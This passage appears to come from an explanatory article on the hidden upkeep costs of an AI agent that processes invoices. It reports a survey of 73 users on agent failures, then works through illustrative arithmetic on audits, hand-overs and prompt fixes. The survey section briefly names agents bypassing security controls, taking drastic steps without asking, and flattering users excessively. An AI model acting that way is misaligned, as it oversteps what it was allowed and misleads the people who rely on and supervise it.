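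People post mostly about memorable failures, so the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five types of failure. Users expected the types they considered most severe to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), such as agents bypassing security controls or taking drastic steps without asking. These ratings are impressions, and unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern. People who had only imagined a failure rated it as more severe and harder to notice than people who had experienced it, though some of them may have experienced it without noticing.

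Users did not reliably remember what had gone wrong. When first asked in the survey for an example from their own experience, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure of this kind. None mentioned an agent that flatters or apologises too much, but when the researchers described that failure to 16 of the users, 13 recognised it from their own work. So a manager who asks the accounts staff whether the agent has caused any trouble lately will probably get an incomplete answer, even from people who have corrected its mistakes all month.

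Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of those proposed by users who had experienced the failure. Each change is quick, but together they produce the long prompts full of exceptions described earlier. Users who had experienced the failure were also more likely than users who had not to suggest checking the agent's work by hand.

Mittal and colleagues didn't measure how many hours supervision takes. One Reddit user complained that watching the agent made a task take several times longer than doing it alone, but people who find supervision quick have less reason to post about it. Users may also underestimate the time they lose. One survey participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the work by hand and adopted new checks, yet rated the failure only slightly serious.

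### The weekly cost of upkeep

Instead of relying on such impressions, a company can add up the hours. These figures are again illustrative. At five minutes an invoice, clerks would need 83.3 hours a week to process 1,000 invoices by hand. With the agent in place, they audit 100 of its decisions and take over 50 invoices each week, which takes 12.5 hours at five minutes each. The company also makes five fixes a week, which matches the number of new invoice types in the earlier example after 40 weeks. If each fix takes two hours, the weekly total is 22.5 hours, 73% less than processing every invoice by hand.

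Because audits and hand-overs take as long here as processing an invoice by hand, the saving has a simple formula:

saving = 1 − (audits + hand-overs) / invoices − (hours of fixes) / (hours by hand)

= 1 − 150/1,000 − 10/83.3 = 73%

Audits use up 10% of the original hours, hand-overs 5% and fixes 12%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hours of upkeep | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
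| As above | 22.5 | 73% |
| 100 hand-overs a week instead of 50 | 26.7 | 68% |
| 200 audits a week instead of 100 | 30.8 | 63% |
| Four hours for each fix instead of two | 32.5 | 61% |
| Sixteen hours for each fix | 92.5 | −11% |

Doubling the time spent on fixes reduces the saving more than doubling the audits or the hand-overs, and that time is also the hardest figure to know in advance. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes a few minutes, but the proper repair for combined invoices, which involved the accounting program, the spending report and 200 saved tests, could easily take several days. If the average fix takes more than about 14 hours, processing every invoice by hand would take the company less time than using the automation. Engineers also usually earn more than clerks. If an hour of an engineer's time costs twice as much as a clerk's, the saving on labour costs is 61%, even when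 a fix takes only two hours.

The number of invoices matters too, because much of the upkeep doesn't shrink with it. Suppose a smaller company receives 250 invoices a week, which take 20.8 hours to process by hand. The company needs just as many audits to notice a rise in the error rate, and a new tax rule takes just as long to add to the prompt. With 100 audits, 13 hand-overs and five fixes, upkeep takes 19.4 hours, so automation saves only 7% of the time. A smaller company would probably meet fewer new types of invoice, which would reduce upkeep. It might also reasonably decide to audit less and accept that it will notice problems later.

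The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the time automatic repair could save. If a tool like PolicyBank or Agent Gym cut the average fix from two hours to 30 minutes, upkeep would fall to 15 hours and the saving would rise from 73% to 82%. Neither paper measured such a reduction. Most of the remaining 15 hours would go to audits and hand-overs, in which people supply the judgements that the repair tool needs.

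A company could also stop the audits and fixes, which would free 18.3 hours a week. Only the hand-overs would remain, at 4.2 hours a week, and the saving would appear to jump to 95%. But in the earlier example, new types of invoice add 26 errors a week by the end of a year without repairs. By then, stopping the audits and fixes saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than about 42 minutes to correct. If the approval limit has also fallen, there are 86 extra errors a week, and the figure drops to 13 minutes. This calculation leaves out money the company can't recover and errors it never hears about because nobody is auditing.
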